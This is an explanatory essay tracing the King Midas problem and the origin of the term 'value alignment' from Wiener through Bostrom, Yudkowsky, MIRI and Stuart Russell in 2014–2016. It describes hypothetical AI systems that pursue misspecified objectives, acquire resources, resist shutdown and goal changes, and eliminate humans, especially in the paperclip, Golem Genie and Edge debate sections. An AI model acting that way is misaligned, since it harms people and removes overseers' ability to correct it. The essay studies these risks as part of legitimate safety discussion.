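# The King Midas problem and how "value alignment" entered the AI debate, 2014–2016

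## What is the King Midas problem, and who stated it before 2014?

The King Midas problem is the worry that a capable enough machine may achieve the goal its designers wrote down while ruining something people care about that the designers left out. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence (AI), used the Greek legend to illustrate the problem in 2014. He called the task of making a machine's objective match human values "value alignment". Over the next two years, he and others used both phrases to argue that people who feared malevolent robots feared the wrong thing. By then the argument was more than fifty years old, and several writers had already made it with other stories.

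### The legend and the machine

The best-known ancient version comes from the Roman poet Ovid, in *Metamorphoses*, which Brookes More translated in 1922. Phrygian country people capture Silenus, the drunken old foster-father of the god Bacchus, and lead him to their king, Midas. Midas recognises an old friend, feasts him for ten days and takes him home. The delighted god lets the king choose his own reward, and Midas asks that whatever he touches should turn to gold. Bacchus agrees, grieving that Midas has chosen harm. The king tries out his power on a twig, a stone, a clod of earth, some wheat and an apple, and all goes well until his servants set the table. Bread stiffens in his hand, meat turns to yellow flakes under his teeth, and the wine in his mouth is liquid gold. Starving and very rich, he begs for release. Bacchus annuls the gift and sends him to wash it off at the source of the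 river that flows past Sardis. (The daughter whom many modern retellings turn to gold does not appear in Ovid.)

Midas's wish corresponds to the objective that designers give a machine, and Bacchus, whose power carries out the wish, corresponds to the machine. The food stands for whatever the objective leaves out. Midas would have said no if asked whether he wanted to starve, but his wish made no exception for food.

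Bacchus wishes Midas well and foresees the trouble that Midas does not, but the disaster happens anyway, so a granter who is neither stupid nor hostile can still do the damage. The legend is milder than the AI argument in two ways. Bacchus can take the gift back, whereas the AI argument mostly concerns mistakes that nobody can reverse. The golden touch also works only on what Midas happens to touch, while a machine with the goal of increasing the supply of gold would search for things to convert.

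### Objective, utility function, optimiser, proxy

In a hypothetical example, a family with forty toys on the living-room floor wants a tidy home. The makers of their household robot give it a camera that counts objects on the floor.

The *objective* is what the makers build the robot to achieve, which here is to have as few objects on the floor as possible. A *utility function* is one way of writing an objective. It assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Here the number is −n, where n is the count of objects on the floor. An *optimiser* is a system that searches for the actions that score highest on its objective. The count is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the tidiness the family wants, which no camera can measure.

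Suppose the family's real preferences, which nobody has written down, give two points for every toy they still own and subtract one for every object on the floor. If t is the number of toys left and n the number of objects on the floor, the score is 2t − n. The robot compares three plans.

| Plan | Objects on the floor, on average (n) | Toys left (t) | Robot's score (−n) | Family's score (2t − n) |
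|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 40 | −40 | 40 |
| Put the toys away each evening | 10 | 40 | −10 | 70 |
| Throw the toys out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot throws the toys out, and the family is worse off than if it had never bought a robot. Its makers gave it a *misspecified objective*, one that differs from what the users want. With the same objective, a robot that could not open the front door or the bin would have put the toys away every evening, and everyone would have been pleased with it. The omission did no damage until the robot had a wider choice of actions, which is why the King Midas problem is defined as the harm that follows when a *powerful* optimiser achieves a misspecified objective.

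### The apprentice, the paw and the genie

Three other tales often stand in for the Midas legend. Norbert Wiener retold all three in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), and they are less interchangeable than they seem.

In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom carry water while his master is away, and the water has nearly drowned him when the master returns. Wanting water is harmless, but the boy cannot stop the broom. Wiener adds that if the boy had needed to search his master's books for the right charm, he might have drowned before he found it. The fable shows a process escaping the control of the person who started it, a problem Midas never quite faces because a god is at hand to undo his wish.

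In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw," a sergeant major brings home from India a talisman that grants three wishes to each of three people. A friend acquires it and wishes for £200. An official then arrives from the factory where the friend's son works, to report that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as a consolation. The second wish brings the son's ghost to the door, and the third sends it away. Unlike Midas's golden bread, the £200 is good to have, and the harm comes from how the wish is granted. An objective can describe a desirable end and still allow any way of reaching it, including ways its author would consider far worse than not reaching it at all.

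The genie story differs from the others because the genie is hostile. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman breaks the seal of Solomon and frees a genie who has vowed to kill him. The natural response to a hostile interpreter is to word a wish as a lawyer would, closing every loophole. The Open-Source Wish Project, an online attempt to write wishes that no genie could spoil, produced a wish for immortality that specified how many days per year an illness could last. Midas has no such opponent, and his wish goes wrong because he gets exactly what he asked for.

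The Midas problem does not require a machine that wants to do harm. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom make this point in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. They argue that a superintelligent machine whose goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, would want the resources that people live on. In a phrase they quote, such a machine "does not love you, nor does it hate you", but people are made of atoms it could use. Most AI researchers find the idea of robots hating people absurd, but that is no reason to dismiss this worry, which requires only that a machine's objective leave out something important and that the machine be powerful enough for the omission to matter.

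### Wiener's bottle factory and war game

Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His article, based on a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959, appeared in *Science* in May 1960. He first argued against the idea that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, citing an IBM checkers program that studied past games to revise how it weighted the factors in a position. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, such programs could beat the people who wrote them. Arthur Samuel, who wrote the IBM program, rejected Wiener's conclusions in the same journal later that year.

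Two of Wiener's examples are misspecified objectives in the full modern sense. In the first, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and its owner may go bankrupt making unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The second concerns the learning machines that Wiener expected to help decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. Their designers would have to train them on a war game, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might secure "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything else, including national survival. This example is stronger than the bottle factory because it explains why the designers have to use a proxy for what they care about.

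Wiener drew a general lesson from the folk tales in his article. When two agencies foreign to each other work together, and one has told the other only part of the purpose, the results will disappoint. He then added a condition that later quotations have tended to shorten. If people cannot usefully interrupt a machine, because it acts so quickly and irrevocably that they lack the information to step in, they need to make certain before starting it that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire" rather than "a colorful imitation of it". Russell's slides, *AI: The Story So Far*, keep the inability to interfere, slightly reworded, but cut both the explanation about speed and the phrase about a colorful imitation.

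The cut makes Wiener seem to be talking only about purposes. He thought a chief cause of danger was that people and machines work on different time scales, so that criticism of the machine arrives too late to matter. A slower machine or a better-informed operator would therefore be a remedy too, along with a better statement of purpose. The article does not mention King Midas.

In 1984 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, added a complication to the problem. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) reprints the passage in a footnote. Minsky repeated the familiar warning that the more methods a servant can choose from, the more accidents the master risks by leaving the choice to the servant. But he also denied that the master has a clear wish that only needs better wording. "Our goals themselves are ambiguous", he wrote. Midas knew what his wish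 had left out once he was hungry, but if Minsky is right, there may be no complete wish to write down, which makes the designer's task harder than the legend suggests.

### Paperclips

The paperclip example, now the most famous in the field, comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which uses it for two purposes. It first illustrates how a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) might differ from a person. The machine could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and could resist any attempt to change that goal. Later, the paper uses the same machine as an example of an engineering accident, in which a well-meaning team makes a mistake in the goal system and the machine converts first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip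 factories.

The paperclip example is a rather poor illustration of a wish that leaves something out, because Midas really did want gold and nobody wants that many paperclips. It does show clearly that a machine can be highly intelligent and still pursue a senseless goal. The same paper contains a case closer to Midas. A superintelligence might bring about a state of affairs that people would now call desirable, but which might turn out to be a "false utopia" that has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing.

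Bostrom already had a partial answer to the problem of badly worded goals. He suggested that designers need not define the goal in detail, because they could use the superintelligence itself to work out what they meant. They would still have to choose its top-level goal, and that choice would be decisive.

By August 2014 he was explaining the paperclip story to journalists step by step. In Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), he said the machine might get rid of humans at once because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips. Human bodies also contain atoms that could become paperclips. Staying switched on and acquiring material are instrumental goals, meaning that they help with almost any other goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that advanced systems would tend to develop them.

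### The mother in the burning building

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the organisation that became MIRI, wrote the most detailed version of the wish argument in 2007. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an "Outcome Pump", a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user controls it by setting the probability of a reset for each outcome. Suppose the pump resets 99% of the futures in which a fair coin lands heads and 1% of those in which it lands tails. Then 1% of the heads futures and 99% of the tails futures survive, so the odds move from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. If the reset probability falls smoothly as some quantity rises, the pump pushes that quantity as high as it can. The pump is an optimiser with no mind, so it rules out malice as the cause of a bad outcome more thoroughly than any of the folk tales.

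A man in a wheelchair sees his mother trapped in a burning building. He can't instruct the pump in English, so he uses a photograph to mark her body and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also has a regret button, and every setting gives a very low score to futures in which the user presses it. As he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on him. That future also scores well because he never presses it.

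The man could forbid explosions, but then his mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each prohibition rules out one way of getting her out, and the pump uses another that a human rescuer would never have considered. The best part of the essay is Yudkowsky's explanation of why the original request sounded safe. People do not notice plans that they rate as hideous, so they assume "get my mother out of the building" already excludes them. The request leaves out many other limits. The man wants his mother alive, unburned and not traumatised, and he would accept the death of the family dog to save her. He would also have to decide whether he would accept the death of a convicted murderer, and whether it would matter if the murderer died trying to save her.

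Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". His story does not fully support that conclusion. It shows that one simple wish fails, that one patch fails, and that the list of further patches has no obvious end. It also relies on a device that can bring about nearly anything physics allows. A pump that could only summon firefighters would have granted the same wish perfectly well. Yudkowsky allowed for this by distinguishing, in effect, between genies that are "not very powerful or intelligent" and those for which no wish is safe, but he did not explain how to tell where the line falls, so the essay does not settle which side systems of middling ability are on.

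In May 2024 he added a note to the essay because people had begun to cite it as a prediction that superintelligent machines would fail to understand human values. He replied that the essay is about the *algorithmic complexity* of human values, meaning the length of the shortest full description of them, and makes no claim about what a machine can understand. In his view, that length matters because it affects how much has to be put into a machine's goals, however much the machine knows.

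### The Golem Genie

In 2012, Muehlhauser and his MIRI colleague Louie Helm proposed a thought experiment that removed haste as a possible explanation for a bad wish. Midas and the man in the wheelchair made their wishes on the spot, but here an unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years. Someone must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe forever, without exception. Muehlhauser and Helm called it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as told and, in one modern telling, polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper.

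Muehlhauser and Helm then considered giving the genie the theories that moral philosophers defend. Told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating a single moment of bliss. Told to minimise suffering, it would find a painless way to kill everyone, since people who do not exist do not suffer. If it were told to satisfy human desires, rewiring people to want only to lie on the ground may be easier than building a world that suits their current desires. Rules do no better, because they conflict and fail to cover every case.

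They blamed two properties of the genie. *Superpower* means that it reaches its goals by methods nobody expects. *Literalness* means that it recognises only precise specifications and ignores what people would call common sense. They expected a very capable machine to have both. They proposed calling it a "machine superoptimizer" rather than a superintelligence, because people expect an intelligent machine to have other good qualities too, such as modesty or honesty. The Midas argument counts against both that expectation and the fear that robots will hate people.

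Literalness is the weaker of the two properties. It could mean that the machine doesn't understand common sense, or that it understands common sense but doesn't act on it. The first would be strange in such a capable machine, and Muehlhauser and Helm did not make clear which they meant. Their chapter's argument is also narrower than its drama suggests. It concerns a future machine with an explicit utility function over states of the world, and in a footnote they excluded the reinforcement learning agents of their day, which learn by maximising a reward signal. They still had hope for the project, and recommended theories that define value by what people would want under ideal conditions, such as having fuller information.

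### Perverse instantiation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) described the designer's difficulty as finding a utility function that captures a goal such as promoting happiness. He called one way of failing "perverse instantiation", in which the machine satisfies the goal as stated but violates the intentions of the people who stated it.

The running example is a request to make people smile, which the philosopher John Danaher discussed in a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He suggested that the programmers may imagine a machine that tells good jokes, but the machine paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile. If they forbid it to touch the muscles, it stimulates the brain to produce the same smiles. If they ask for happiness instead, it can put electrodes into people's pleasure centres, or reduce each person to a digital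 recording of bliss that plays on a loop.

The patches fail one after another, much as they do in the burning building, but this time the programmers improve their target as they go. They move from smiles, an obviously crude proxy for happiness, to happiness itself. Serious philosophers have defended happiness as a goal, but the machine's pursuit of it also goes wrong.

Bostrom also settled the ambiguity that the Golem Genie had left. *Superintelligence* answers the objection that such a clever machine would know what its programmers meant. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, the machine may know this, but its goal is still what they wrote. The machine is then like Ovid's Bacchus, who saw what Midas needed but granted what he asked. The guide also lists what makes such failures "malignant" in Bostrom's sense. They presuppose a great deal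 of success, since only a very competent machine could cause them, and they allow no second attempt, whereas Midas could undo his wish by bathing in a river.

### What was new after 2014

Few people outside a small circle had read any of this. Miles Brundage wrote in a 2015 review that before *Superintelligence*, the subject had mostly stayed in conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and books by journalists. The Golem Genie had appeared in one of the volumes he cited. Even Wiener's warning was little known. In July 2013 a contributor to LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's essays, posted extracts under the title *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* and remarked on how strongly they overlapped with the forum's discussions of AI risk.

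Russell brought a different standing to the argument when he made it in a comment for the website Edge in late 2014. He was neither a philosopher nor a campaigner, and a large share of the world's AI researchers had learned the subject from his textbook. The 2010 edition of that textbook already contained a related argument, so the idea was not new to him either. Muehlhauser and Helm cite that edition, alongside a 1958 philosophy paper, for the example of a machine that ends human suffering by killing all humans. The change in 2014 was in the speaker, the audience and the name for the argument. Russell's later slides place Wiener's sentence next to King Midas, whom they date to about 540 BCE, under the heading "Value misalignment".

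Russell's one addition, in the same slides, was to point out that AI, economics, statistics, operations research and control theory all assume that the utility function is supplied from outside. While Bostrom and Yudkowsky had described a mistake that the builders of a future superintelligence might make, Russell was describing an assumption that his own colleagues relied on every day, and he thought it also caused trouble for ordinary machines in human surroundings.

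## How did "value alignment" enter the public argument in 2014?

In May 2014, The Independent published a warning about AI that Russell had written with the physicists Stephen Hawking of Cambridge and Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The article mentioned neither the King Midas problem nor value alignment. The newspaper titled it *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, tying it to a Hollywood film about highly intelligent machines that was then in cinemas, and named only Hawking in the headline.

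### A warning about control

Most of the article is about power. The four scientists expected enormous benefits from AI, and wrote that success in creating it would be the biggest event in human history and possibly the last. They mentioned autonomous weapons as a near-term danger and economic upheaval as a medium-term one. For the longer term, they pointed out that no law of physics prevents arranging particles into something that computes better than a human brain. Machines cleverer than people could repeatedly improve their own design, as Irving Good had realised in 1965. Such machines might outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that nobody understands. The scientists wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

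Self-improvement could explain how a machine becomes very powerful, but the four gave no reason why a powerful machine would do anything its makers disliked. They never mentioned objectives or values. They asked whether, if an alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, we would just tell it to call when it got here and leave the lights on. The comparison works well as a complaint about complacency, but it draws attention away from the question of objectives, because aliens would bring their own purposes, whereas people choose the purpose of a machine. (The comparison seems to have been Russell's, since a contributor to *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a set of essays on Edge, credited him with it.) Readers who wondered about the machine's goals had only the film to go on.

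Reporters soon paired Hawking with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. On 21 June CNBC ran a piece by Alan Wastler headlined "Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and fearing the machine". Hawking had made international headlines again by January 2015, according to a prompt Edge sent its contributors, reprinted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. This time he had said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The line contains no reason either. The publisher of *What to Think About Machines That Think*, the book of replies to the prompt, then used it in advertising. Krakovna's (2015) summary of one of Russell's public lectures, *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, begins with news media "full of dire warnings" from Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates.

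### Lanier's religion of AI

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, was thinking about the June reports when he visited John Brockman, the editor of Edge, in November. Lanier talked for an hour without interruption. Brockman published the talk as *The Myth Of AI* (2014) on 14 November and invited other contributors to reply in up to 500 words.

Lanier objected to the story that AI techniques are leading to a new and superior form of life, not to the techniques themselves. He had been chief scientist of the company that Google bought to get into face recognition, and he said he loved that kind of work. In his view, the people who look forward to a takeover by machines and the people who dread it both believe this story, and it is a religious one. It has an end of days, which believers call the singularity, a being with supreme power over the world, and a priesthood. He argued that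 throughout history, people who thought they were serving a god were often serving the elite who spoke for it.

Lanier's main example of the new priesthood was automatic translation. The translation programs of the time matched phrases against a huge stock of human translations, which needed fresh examples every day because slang and current events kept changing. Millions of human translators supplied those examples without knowing it and without pay. Lanier argued that it is easy to ignore these translators if the public thinks of the program as a freestanding intelligent being.

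That is a serious complaint about money and credit, but it doesn't bear on whether fears about AI are sound. Lanier addressed those fears with a thought experiment about cheap, 3-D-printed drones that fly around killing people. He thought it hardly mattered whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI system sent them out. In his view, the harm comes from the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world, and society has to find some way to stop people from doing harm with it. He saw talk of runaway algorithms as a way to avoid this unpleasant political job.

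Lanier's thought experiment keeps the drones the same in both versions, so it leaves out the possibility that a more capable controller would find or build other actuators, or persuade people to act for it. Muehlhauser, replying for MIRI a few days later, compared the argument to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their intelligence. Lanier is right about a machine that controls only one drone, and the household robot that could not open the front door was harmless for the same reason.

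Elsewhere in the talk, Lanier came closer to the Midas problem, apparently without noticing. A recommendation engine learns people's tastes from their choices, but its earlier recommendations have influenced those choices. Lanier said that nobody can tell where measurement ends and manipulation begins, and that such a system may simply find out which manipulations work. He called the result "a mass incompetence, as opposed to Skynet", the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. The recorded choices are a proxy for what people would like if left alone, and a system can improve its score by changing the people. Lanier used this example to show what believers in the myth overlook, but it also shows a machine doing what its owners asked and producing something worse than they wanted.

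### Pinker's alpha males

In his reply, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker criticized the motives that frightening stories about AI attribute to machines. He wrote that such stories "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. The goal itself has to come from somewhere else, so he argued that intelligence alone gives a robot no reason to depose its masters or massacre bystanders. He attributed human despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped the testosterone-sensitive brain circuits of one species of primate. He repeated the argument in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, where he found it telling that many technological prophets never imagine AI developing "along female lines".

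Pinker's argument is a good one against the robots in films, but the people at MIRI and Oxford already accepted its main premise. Bostrom calls this premise the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a machine of any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. The paperclip machine illustrates it. The premise is less reassuring than Pinker thought, because it implies that intelligence does not bring kindness or common sense any more than it brings a lust for power.

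Muehlhauser welcomed the agreement in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*, which he posted on 18 November. He thought the danger came from a machine's instrumental goals, the things it wants as a means to something else, whereas Pinker had looked for a reason to take over the world among the things it wants for their own sake. A machine that wants only to calculate as many digits of pi as it can would have a reason to convert everything available into computers, as the paperclip machine would into paperclips. It would also have a reason to get rid of people, who can build nuclear bombs and rival AI systems that might interrupt it. Muehlhauser claimed that the same reasoning applies to almost any goal.

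"Almost any" is a strong claim, and he did not defend it there. Muehlhauser raised two objections in a parenthesis: a machine that had to calculate a million digits and then stop would not obviously need the planet, and a machine clever enough to take over might realize that its makers had never meant it to. He referred readers to chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* for the replies. Anyone who followed the debate only on Edge and MIRI's blog would have learned why Pinker's objection failed to address the argument he was criticizing, but would have seen little of the case for that argument.

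Another contributor, the physicist Lee Smolin, was puzzled that the whole case seemed to rest on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Muehlhauser answered that neither MIRI nor Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford made that argument. He cited a survey in which the median leading AI scientist gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070, and said that he and Bostrom gave later years more weight than the survey respondents did. They wanted the work to start early because they expected it to take decades.

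Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, could not see what an AI would gain by making itself unalterable. Muehlhauser replied that a machine is more likely to achieve its present goals if it keeps them, so it would resist changes to them unless it strongly trusted whoever was making the changes. Kelly had also written that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted. Muehlhauser pointed to the trading algorithms that nearly bankrupted the financial firm Knight Capital faster than any human could react. Wiener had worried about this mismatch between machine and human speed in 1959, and at Knight Capital it did harm without any superintelligence.

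Muehlhauser's example of computing as many digits of pi as possible shows what a machine might do with an odd goal. It still doesn't explain how a sensible designer could come to give a machine a bad goal, because no sensible person would ask for that.

### "Of Myths and Moonshine"

Russell addressed that question in a short comment, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), which began with an example from nuclear physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day, according to the historian Richard Rhodes, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction while crossing a London street. In March 1939 Szilard demonstrated fission in uranium and went home convinced that "the world was headed for grief". The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested in his own comment that centuries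 pass between a dismissal like Rutherford's and the breakthrough, and Russell replied that Szilard's idea had come within hours.

The anecdote is a single case, chosen because the expert turned out to be wrong, and Russell did not claim it proved anything about AI. He said nobody needs a proof, only a convincing argument that the chance of disaster is more than infinitesimal. This is a low standard, but a reasonable one if the disaster is human extinction and the proposed response is more research.

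Russell then agreed with the other contributors that many arguments had been unconvincing, especially those that applied Moore's law bluntly or relied on machines spontaneously developing consciousness and evil intent. Smolin and Pinker were right about the arguments they had chosen to answer, but Russell complained that they and others had ignored the more substantial ones from Omohundro and Bostrom.

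Russell wrote that the real concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", in a part of the comment that FHI quoted at length on its website. By quality he meant the expected utility of an action's outcomes, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A decision can be excellent by this measure and dreadful for everyone affected, because the measure takes the utility function for granted, and that function presumably comes from a human designer. Russell described the danger using only the standard that researchers in his field already used to judge whether a machine was deciding well.

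The comment's first claim is that the utility function may not match the values of the human race, which are at best very hard to pin down. The second is Omohundro's point that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and to acquire resources. Pinker's objection does not apply to this second claim. A wrong utility function is a nuisance if anyone can switch the machine off, and a machine that protects itself might be welcome if its objective is exactly right. The two problems are worse together, because the machine has a mistaken objective and a reason to prevent people from correcting it.

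Russell wrote that if an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system can affect, the system will often set the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about, as the toys were in the tidy living room. He compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. In all three, he wrote, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Only the Midas story fits that description exactly, and Russell mentioned it once, near the bottom of a long web page.

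Russell added that a highly capable system with access to the world's information, billions of screens and most of its infrastructure could do things that nobody could reverse. He stressed that improving machine decisions, whatever the utility function, was the ordinary aim of a field that spent billions a year, not "the secret plot of some lone evil genius". In May, the four scientists had warned in The Independent of machines that people might fail to control. The biggest change from that article was that in November Russell told his colleagues they had defined success in their own work badly.

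Russell proposed that AI researchers change their field's goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He opposed regulating basic research because he thought regulation would be infeasible and misdirected. He called the task "the value alignment problem" and said that people would have to solve it even for fairly unintelligent machines that work around humans. He was optimistic, provided that AI researchers came to see the problem as part of their subject, much as nuclear fusion researchers regard containment as part of theirs.

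"Provably" is an awkward word here, because a proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved, and Russell had just said that human values are very difficult to pin down. The comparison with fusion is also imperfect, because a reactor produces no power unless it contains its fuel, so its builders cannot postpone containment, whereas a company can sell a machine with a slightly wrong objective for years. Russell's remark about unintelligent machines partly answers this, since no family would keep a robot that threw out the toys, but it covers only the failures that customers notice and object to.

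He also left open whose values he meant. He wrote of "the human race", but *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, reports that people in AI, when pressed, typically said they meant the values of the user. Those "values" were closer to what economists call preferences. Serving a user is very different from serving humanity, because a machine could serve its owner's preferences perfectly and still harm other people.

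The institutes that had been making the argument for years were delighted. FHI announced that Russell had described FHI's own position, and Muehlhauser noted that Russell had echoed some of MIRI's points. They were right about the overlap, and their announcements show that they saw little new in what Russell said.

### When did the comment appear?

Russell posted his comment in the second half of November 2014, probably on the 18th or soon after. Bibliographies usually give 14 November, the date at the top of Lanier's piece, but that is almost certainly too early. Muehlhauser answered several of the Edge contributors on 18 November, then updated his post to say that Russell "has now added" a reply, which he would hardly have written if the reply had been there all along. Readers were sharing the comment online before the end of the month, so it was up by then.

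A few days would not normally matter, but MIRI was changing its vocabulary that same week.

### Who named the problem?

Russell usually gets the credit. In an answer to the LessWrong question *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a computer scientist who writes as davidad traced "AI alignment" to the phrase "the value alignment problem" in Russell's November essay. By davidad's account, Rob Bensinger of MIRI picked it up from the essay, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and the researcher Paul Christiano was using it by 2016.

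The dates make the first step of this account doubtful. Bensinger later checked the drafts of MIRI's research agenda and reported that they still used "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's older name for the goal, on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI would have had about two days to take the word from Russell's published comment. Bensinger recalls that Russell suggested the term to MIRI directly in 2014, which fits the dates much better. He also noticed that earlier drafts already contained phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", so MIRI was using "aligned" as an ordinary word before adopting it as a name.

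This evidence varies in quality. Russell's comment and the agenda are both public. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, the agenda, was saved by a web archive on 3 January 2015 and defines an "aligned" system as one smarter than humans that reliably pursues beneficial goals. The October and November dates rest on one employee's report of what he found in MIRI's files, which is weaker evidence than a published draft but stronger than a memory. The account of Russell's suggestion to MIRI rests only on memory. The report that Russell denied coining the name is also second-hand, from someone who later asked him at a public event. The two recollections need not conflict, since Russell could have recommended a phrase he did not invent.

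In online notes to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares wrote that their paper "Corrigibility" introduced the term "AI alignment problem". They wrote the paper, which is about how to build a machine that lets its makers correct it, in 2014 with two co-authors and presented it at a workshop in Austin in January 2015. They were describing their own work about ten years later, and the agenda, which came from the same small group in the same few months, is another candidate for the term's first use. Their claim does not conflict with Russell's, because "value alignment" and "AI alignment" are different terms. MIRI's writers came to use "AI alignment" for the whole field of research, and credited Russell with "value alignment problem" as the name of its main part, matching a machine's preferences to human ones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark helped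 to found, said more cautiously that Russell had "helped pioneer the idea of value alignment".

He was not the first to use the term. Shapiro and Schachter (2002) had used it twelve years earlier in the title of *User-agent value alignment*, a report for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They started from the principal–agent problem in economics, in which a principal delegates a job to an agent with different values and has to find incentives that make the agent serve the principal's aims. In their version, the principal is a user and the agent is a machine. The two lack even a common way of framing the problem, because the machine can perceive and do only a few things. Shapiro and Schachter identified conditions for trust between user and machine and claimed to prove, by construction, that these conditions can always be created.

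A 2004 paper at another of the association's symposia was even closer to Russell's wording. It attributed unintended effects to the machine's poor representation of the user's interests, and proposed a method of aligning the machine's objective function with human utility so that the machine would "provably act in their users' best interests". Neither paper concerns machines that resist correction or endanger humanity. When davidad looked up the 2002 paper, he found only 18 citations, and he thought it only plausible that Russell had got the phrase from that paper.

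In January 2015 the name was still unsettled. One essayist in Edge's collection that month called the central issue the "value loading problem", Bostrom's term. Russell never used "alignment" consistently. According to Davidad, Russell later turned to "robustly beneficial AI", then "provably beneficial AI", and finally "the problem of control", which went into the subtitle of his 2019 book. Christiano, meanwhile, had renamed his blog from *AI Control* to *AI Alignment*.

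## How far did the new framing spread in 2015 and 2016?

By January 2017, research institutes were using "value alignment" as the usual name for a research problem, but newspapers had only partly taken up the argument behind it. Some reporters explained that a machine could do harm by pursuing a badly chosen objective, while others kept writing about malevolent AI. The phrase, the argument and the Midas legend spread separately, and Russell himself often used one without the other two.

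### Better at making decisions

In January 2015 Russell answered Edge's question to its contributors about machines that think. He thought his colleagues were confusing getting better at making decisions with making better decisions. A machine can do the first without the second because, as he had argued in November, it may be maximising the wrong utility function. His example this time was the paperclip machine rather than Midas. He wrote that its decisions would be "just plain dumb", however incredible the technologies it invented.

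Russell agreed with Bostrom about what the machine would do, but refused to call its decisions good. His wording helps answer readers who are sure that such an intelligent machine could not do something so stupid. Even if they call the machine stupid, they still have to explain what would stop it.

Russell also asked who is at fault when an AI system behaves stupidly. AI researchers take the utility function as given, so when a system does something terrible, they can praise its decisions and blame the function. We wouldn't accept that excuse from a person. We expect people to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works, and Russell thought machines should do the same. On this view, a machine that cannot learn human values is unfinished, and engineers may well find that problem more inviting than a warning about extinction. The comparison with people is loose, though, because someone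 who learns what others value usually has some wish to respect it. A machine would act on those values only if its designers had built it to.

He called research on value alignment "well worth pursuing" because of the danger from machines more capable than people and because domestic robots and self-driving cars would need to share a good deal of the human value system, which he considered a much more immediate reason. He was hopeful because people have written and filmed an enormous amount about what they do and what they think of each other's conduct, and because companies would profit from getting it right. But he conceded that nobody yet understood how far a more capable machine would increase the damage from small errors in its values. If the increase is very small, the King Midas problem is much less frightening.

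### What the open letter asked for

In the same month, Russell drafted an open letter and was the first to sign it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), gathered more than 8,000 signatures, and the counter on its web page later reached 11,251. Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not use the phrase "value alignment" or mention superintelligence, extinction or Midas.

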